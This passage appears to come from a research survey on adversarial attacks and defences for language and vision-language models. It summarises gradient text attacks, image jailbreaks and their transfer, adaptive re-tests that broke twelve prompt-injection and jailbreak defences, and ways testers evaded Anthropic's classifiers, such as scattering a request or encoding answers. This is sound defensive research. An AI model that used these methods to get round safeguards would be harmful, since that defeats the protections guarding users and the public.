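Edits chosen without any search reveal even less. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, applied a fixed sequence of misspellings, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase to a few spam messages, and a spam filter still caught them all. They also used PGD to reduce the accuracy of an MNIST network from 98.63% to 0.41% at ε = 0.30. They concluded that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of input, but they searched for the worst change only in the images.

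### Chatbots that withstood text attacks but not pictures

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two text attacks on chatbots, ARCA (published earlier that year) and GBDA (from the 2021 paper on text transformers). The attacker knew the model's weights, could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, and tried to make the model produce a short toxic phrase. Chat software inserts its own markers after the user's message, so the attacker doesn't control the last tokens the model reads, which makes the task harder than in earlier tests.

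The table gives the success rates when the added tokens come before or after the user's question. Of the three models, only Vicuna was aligned, meaning its developers had trained it to avoid harmful output.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The attacks' failure on Vicuna was almost no evidence that the model was robust, because the attacks usually fail even when a solution is known to exist. Carlini and colleagues showed this with test cases built on GPT-2. They tried huge numbers of short token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages until one made the model produce a very unlikely next word. They then ran each attack to look for any sequence of the same length that produced the same word. ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%.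 With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

By contrast, using PGD to alter an input picture made Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter produce the chosen toxic text every time, within 500 steps. In these multimodal models, a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called an adapter or projector converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model normally receives for tokens. An attacker can compute gradients from the model's output all the way back to the pixels, so PGD applies almost unchanged.

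The average change had an ℓ2 length of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of only three to five.

The text and image results differ partly because the text attacker had only 30 tokens, while the image attacker could change every pixel by any amount. The image attacks prove that some vectors make the language model misbehave, but those vectors may not match any sequence of real tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search would find harmful text inputs for aligned models too.

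*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-based search that found strings of text that defeated refusals across many different requests. Strings computed on open models also worked on the leading commercial chatbots of the time, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Aligned models had withstood earlier text attacks mainly because those attacks used poor search methods. How widely the strings transfer is still in dispute, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade et al., 2024) found that transfer between models was inconsistent.

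*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses among them by their true loss, which is why it succeeded without a more accurate gradient. That paper replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, which also doesn't have to be exact because the true loss is still used to choose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still calls gradient attacks on text brittle, because the attacker has to convert continuous vectors back into tokens.

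Some newer models also turn images into tokens, using a step that has no useful gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) replaced this step with a smooth approximation, much as BPDA does for rounding. Their images obtained harmful information from Meta's Chameleon models for 72.5% of prompts, and outperformed text attacks with the same objective while using a third of the computation. Turning images into tokens therefore masked the gradient but did not make the models robust.

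### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

An attacker can't compute gradients on a commercial model whose weights are secret, so the practical threat from these pictures depends on whether they transfer from other models. Adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers, and GCG's strings had transferred between language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected the same of image jailbreaks and tested more than 40 open models. They optimised each picture to make harmful answers more likely across a set of requests, then had Claude 3 Opus score the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness.

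Every picture worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the developers had given the language model safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. A picture computed on eight models at once worked on all eight, in about as many steps as one model would take, but failed on every model outside the group.

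Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases:

- They started several models from identical weights and gave some of them extra training data. A picture made for the first raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first.
- They trained one model for longer. A picture made after one pass through the data scored about 40% after three passes, when the same model scored about 30% without an attack.
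- They trained the adapter separately before the rest of the model. The pictures then didn't transfer at all, although the starting weights were identical.
- They computed a picture on eight close relatives of the target. It scored near the maximum, except when the target was the model with the separately trained adapter.

They say they failed to achieve transfer despite serious effort, but they don't claim it is impossible. They suggest that a picture may give the attacker too much freedom. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allow about 10^104 strings, while a picture of 512 × 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions. With so many options, the search may settle on one that exploits peculiarities of the attacked models.

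Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed another explanation. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the second stores its internal vectors rotated in a random direction and undoes the rotation at the output. Any change to the input then affects both networks equally, but a change made for the first network's internal vectors will usually point in the wrong direction when added to the second's. Ignoring sign, its average effect on the second network is only √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the number of internal dimensions. That is about 1.2% for H = 4,096, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

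Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between language models by optimising 80 embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. The embeddings worked inconsistently from run to run on the model under attack, and almost never on models from other developers. Text strings transferred much better. The group computed strings using two models at a time from the main set that Schaeffer's group had used, then tried them on 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%. Text attacks could therefore transfer between models in the same set where image attacks had not.

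On this account, a picture acts like a change to internal vectors because each model's adapter translates pictures in its own way. This would explain why training the adapter separately stopped transfer completely. Gupta and colleagues also tested attacks that skipped the adapter and directly optimised the vectors the language model normally receives from it, and these attacks did transfer.

The classification of pictures is the weak point. Two models receive the same pixels just as they receive the same words, so the definition alone doesn't establish that pictures belong with internal vectors. The theory also assumes that networks differ only by a rotation, and the experiments on pictures covered only models with a separate adapter.

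### Making a model misdescribe a picture

Adversarial pictures transfer much better if the attacker only wants the model to describe something that isn't in the picture. M-Attack, the method in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), alters a picture until several open vision encoders respond to it as they would to a different picture. The attacker then gives the altered picture to a commercial model. The table compares results from three papers, which used different encoders and pictures.

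| Test | Model | Success of M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* | GPT-4o | 85% |
| | Gemini 2.0 | 76% |
| | Claude 3.5 | 17% |
| *DarkLLM* (2026) | GPT-4o | 65% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 34% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 42% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* | GPT-5 | 96% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% |

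These results limit what one can conclude from the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between models. Vision encoders seem to respond to an image's content similarly enough that attacks that make one model misidentify it also work on others. A jailbreak has to control what the language model does next, which may depend much more on the details of the adapter. No experiment here varies only the attacker's goal while keeping the models and method fixed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

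Claude's resistance to earlier transfer attacks was a poor guide to how it would fare against a later one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used an open model's answers about partly covered pictures to decide which regions to alter. With no queries to the target, their attack succeeded on 64% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 93% with GPT-5. Using the target's own answers instead took 121 queries per picture and raised the rates to 70%, 85% and 97%. When they used no such answers, the rate for Claude fell to 19%.

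Those rates are based on 100 pairs of pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The definition of success was also generous, since an attack counted if a language model scored the similarity between the new description and a description of the target picture at 0.3 or higher. The stronger version of the attack got all three of the target's keywords into the description only 22% of the time on GPT-5 and 13% on Claude.

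As with image classifiers, it is also easier to make these models err than to make them give a specific wrong answer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack misled Claude 3.5 on 52% of pictures but produced the attacker's chosen description on only 7%.

Whether newer models are more robust depends on the attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked small commercial models whether altered pictures and captions matched. One attack succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano and 33% on GPT-5-nano, from which the paper concludes that the GPT-5 series is more robust. M-Attack's 96% success rate on the full GPT-5 shows that this doesn't hold for every attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.4, reports that simple transfer attacks are less effective on commercial models because these differ more from the open ones. It uses several open models and varied inputs to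 compensate.

Small open models vary just as widely. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. The low rate on Phi-3.5-Vision may only mean that the attack is poorly suited to that model.

### Which findings carry over from image classifiers

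Of the findings on image classifiers, the existence of adversarial examples carries over most clearly to language models. Researchers have used exhaustive search, gradient-guided search over tokens and PGD on images to find inputs that defeat a language model's training. Vulnerability to an attacker with full access also carries over, at least for open models that accept images. Safety training made no visible difference to how quickly Schaeffer's group defeated these models.

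Gradients guide an attack reliably and with little computation only where the input is continuous. On text, which is discrete, the gradient narrows down the candidate inputs, but the attacker must then run the model on many of them to find one that works. A failed gradient attack on text is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on images. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* shows how to check an attack's strength by first running it on problems with a known solution.

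Transfer depends on what the attacker wants and on how closely the models are related. The second condition matters when a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights secret, because an attacker can still study the original. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, saved 13 versions, and found that attacks on the embeddings of one version often worked just as well on the others. A user who can only type text can't submit such embeddings. Users can submit adversarial images to models that accept them, but in Schaeffer's tests these images lost most of their effect on later versions of the same model as training continued.

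## Defences for language models and how they were re-tested

Adversarial training needs a new attack on every batch. This is practical for images, where PGD takes only a few gradient steps, but much slower for language models, because GCG has to try hundreds of token swaps at each step. R2D2, published in 2024, used GCG attacks to train a language model and was the first adversarial training method to improve robustness to several kinds of jailbreak. Even with GCG shortened to five steps, each attack took 2,570 passes through the model.

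### Training on altered embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoided the token search by attacking the embeddings. Their attack takes ten gradient steps and can move each token's vector in a harmful request by a small ℓ2 distance, in most settings 5 to 10% of an average embedding's length. Users can't type such vectors, so they wanted to know whether resistance to these attacks would carry over to text-based attacks.

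The min-max objective changes slightly, because the attack is targeted. Their first method, CAT, finds the change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and then trains the weights θ to

minimise: − log p(safe answer | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(helpful answer | ordinary request)

The safe answer is a fixed one-line refusal. Without the third term, a model can do well by refusing everything. A second method, CAPO, drops the third term and uses the original model as a reference. It trains the model under attack to favour the safe answer over the harmful one more strongly than the original model does without an attack, by a fixed margin. At the usual setting, the target odds of the safe answer over the harmful one are about 7.4 times the original model's.

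Each embedding attack takes 20 passes, and each R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as many. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. CAPO and CAT used fewer partly because they trained on fewer attacked requests.

The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves a prompt by trial and error, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The last two columns give the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered and its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality marked out of 10.

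| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
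| Zephyr-7B, embedding attacks | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to GCG and AutoDAN, but not always to PAIR, which still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the CAT version of Mistral. (For R2D2 under PAIR, the paper's text gives 40%, but its table gives 60%.) With 40 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. Zephyr's chat score also fell substantially, from 7.28 to 5.51.

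R2D2 refused more than half of the harmless requests. These were phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in its training data, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands regardless of their content. It would refuse a plain command for a story but answer the same request put politely, and rephrasing also got it to answer some harmful requests. The problem had not shown up in standard knowledge tests because researchers usually run them without the chat format in which the model refuses. With the chat format, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. The embedding-trained Zephyr did only somewhat better, refusing 217.

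The same fine-tuning without attacks gave almost no robustness, so the attacks were essential to the gains. Training with a single attack step instead of ten lowered GCG's success on a small Gemma model by 62.5 points, at least as much as the ten-step version. Single-step training on images risks catastrophic overfitting, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested the single-step model only with GCG, which might not reveal it. They did check their main models with an embedding attack of unlimited size, which broke all of them, as it should if an attacker can use the models' gradients.

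### Training on altered activations

Fine-tuning may teach a model to suppress a harmful ability without removing it, so a new jailbreak could recover it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore trained models against attacks on their internal activations. They expected these activations to represent ideas more abstractly than the embeddings do, so that the training would affect more of the circuitry behind the harmful behaviour.

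Write f for the part of the model that turns text into activations and g for the part that turns activations into an answer. One step of the method is

attack: find the δ within the limit that minimises the loss of g(f(x) + δ) on the harmful answer

train: change θ to minimise the loss of g(f(x) + δ) on the safe answer

They found the perturbation δ with PGD and applied it only at the tokens of the user's request. After some experimenting, they attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit.

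The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning towards safe answers and away from harmful ones. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU |
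|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with attacks on embeddings and activations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The more robust model scored about two and a half points lower on MMLU, and training it took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, measured in passes through the model, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours as the new method. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of attacking activations from that of attacking embeddings, because the last row includes both.

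Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successes were false alarms, so the true success rates may be lower. However, nobody had designed these attacks to beat this defence, and the researchers found by hand some prompts that did beat it. In a separate experiment, models trained this way were slower to relearn knowledge that the researchers had tried to erase, which gives some support to their idea that the training removes abilities.

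### Larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether size alone makes a model harder to attack. They turned language models from two families, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. This let them clearly define a successful attack as one that flips a correct label. The attacks added a short string to the end of the text.

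Without safety training, larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. GCG fooled the smallest model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, each adding 200 new attacked examples, and later dropped below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more.

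Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2% as the defender trains for longer. At every model size they studied, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a hundredfold increase in training would raise it only tenfold. The balance shifted towards the defender in larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation from spam filters and similar classifiers, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using the kind of attack the defender trained against.

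The second assumption matters a great deal. Models trained on GCG also resisted a weaker attack called BEAST. When the attack string moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When it moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Image classifiers similarly lose robustness when the norm or ε changes, but with language models the attacker only had to move the string, not lengthen it.

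### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more steps helps models resist attacks. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that have since been superseded, and did no adversarial training.

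Longer reasoning helped most where the rules were clear. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases it rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings. It helped against optimised embeddings, but did not stop the attack once the attacker controlled enough of them.

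By contrast, an automated attacker that kept rewording requests for help with misuse succeeded within a few tries, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. The attacker usually removed the harmful intent from the request, so a general answer might not break the model's policy, but the grader still counted it as a successful attack. On that reading, the model didn't fail, but the test gives no evidence that reasoning helps when a policy is open to interpretation.

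Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five reasoning-time settings without knowing which was in use. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three in the middle. That is an improvement, but a person willing to try twenty or thirty prompts would still usually succeed.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the tests on 12 open models, with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Its prompt included an explicit instruction not to follow them, so longer reasoning may mainly have helped it apply that rule. On harmful requests, longer reasoning again brought no clear gain, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit.

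Wu and colleagues also counted a failure whenever unsafe text appeared in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, longer reasoning made models less robust. One model's score against planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. A decline is almost inevitable, because every extra token is another chance to fail. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the risk would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whereas an instruction to send an email does no harm until the model acts on it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, since some models call outside tools while they reason.

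*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, because they can still follow a safety rule when the input is adversarial. If so, longer reasoning can complement adversarial training but not replace it.

### Twelve defences re-tested

Most of these studies used standard attacks that had not been adapted to the defence. In October 2025 a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a language-model counterpart to the 2018 re-test of defences for image classifiers. The group adapted its attacks to each of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

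They used four families of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns to write attacks by trial and error), evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human attackers. The table gives the highest success rates that the paper's main text reports for the automated attacks.

| Defence | Approach | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | over 95% |
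| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
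| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Earlier tests had found much lower success rates. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%, and a benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences. The search beat MELON 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

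Gradient methods were the least dependable of the four. They reached 96% against RPO, but the re-testers call them "still unreliable" on text and recommend attacks that work with words directly. People did best, with more than 500 contestants in an online contest together succeeding in every scenario, including 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. This shows that surviving the search is poor evidence of robustness, but not that a typical person beats the search, because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program.

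The re-testers chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, so the results, like those of the image re-tests, don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the strongest. They allowed themselves a lot of computation and gave the search each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. But they checked the successes by hand, and a generous set-up is unlikely to explain near-total failure across four different approaches.

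The three defences that trained on attacks used examples prepared in advance with fixed methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares this with early adversarial training on images, which failed until researchers began computing strong attacks during training. The methods of Xhonneux and Sheshadri do compute new attacks during training, but neither was among the twelve re-tested defences. No one has therefore tested their low attack success rates by trying to break these methods specifically.

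### How far the parallel with image defences goes

In both fields, adaptive attacks removed most of the protection defenders had reported. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the situation is worse for language models because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An image attack succeeds if the model mislabels the image and the change is within ε. Harmful text has no such definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge it. The judge can count a useless answer as harmful because it isn't a refusal, and an attacker can sometimes fool the judge too. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses. Because jailbreaks have no natural ε, nobody can compile an equivalent of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard or certify robustness as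 randomised smoothing does.

Language models are harder to defend partly because the best attacks come from people. PGD lets a defender run a strong attack thousands of times during training, but no comparable method can generate the attacks people devise. Defences are also harder to evaluate because companies change their models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

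The argument is convincing for language models in general, but researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question. Howe and colleagues did so by using classifiers. A developer can also choose a short list of dangerous questions, decide in advance what a harmful answer must contain, and measure how hard it is for people to get one. The result provides little evidence about other kinds of misuse, but it lets the developer measure progress.

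Defenders of language models also benefit when a jailbreak leaves the model confused, because the attacker then gains much less than from a misclassified picture, which is a complete success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) measured this loss of ability on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of jailbreak. The wide gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's accuracy.

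### Safeguards that raise the attacker's cost

A safeguard that someone can break may still be worth having if breaking it takes more skill or time than most attackers will devote to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* partly agrees, describing detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks. But it also argues that a defence someone can break in a day on rented hardware is not secure in the way cryptography is. The case for layered safeguards therefore depends on how much harder they make an attack.

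Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements among the studies discussed here. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen the inputs and outputs of its chatbot, Claude. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first test, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get Claude to answer all of a set of ten forbidden questions. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and came close to preventing universal jailbreaks. That version also added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

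Further testing showed that attackers could evade classifiers that screened inputs and outputs separately. They could scatter a request so that no part of the input looked harmful, or have the answer written in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the question and answer together. Because this used 50% more compute, they then added a smaller classifier that screens everything first and sends only the suspicious 10% or so to the larger one.

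They paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Queries per high-risk attack | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
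| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |

The four complete attacks on the oldest version took an average of 27 hours to find, and the single one on the next version took 100 hours. With so few attacks, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Even if they were equally strong, the newer one would have had two or fewer of the 15 high-risk attacks about a quarter of the time. The questions and payments also changed before the third test, so the improvement is less certain than it appears from the rates.

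The final version adds a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. Claude produces these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It screens all the traffic, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier examines whatever it flags. The system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that checked question and answer together, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

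This is good evidence that the safeguards make one kind of misuse slow and difficult for people who enter such contests. It is weaker evidence about the most capable attackers, because contest testers had already missed a universal jailbreak once. No paid tester found one for the two-stage version, but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These figures date from January 2026. In testing its own system, Anthropic chose the questions, set the payments and used language models to grade the answers. The figures don't show how well later models or other companies' models resist attack, or what the situation is in late 2026. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not include these classifiers among the twelve defences it tested, so the figures lack the kind of independent re-test that changed the assessment of those defences.

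Making attacks take more effort also works better against some threats than others. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs many detailed, correct answers from a service whose operator can watch for repeated attempts. A prompt injection may need to succeed only once to send out a private file, and the attacker can develop the text on a copy of the defence before using it. MetaSecAlign and the detectors were meant to stop prompt injections.
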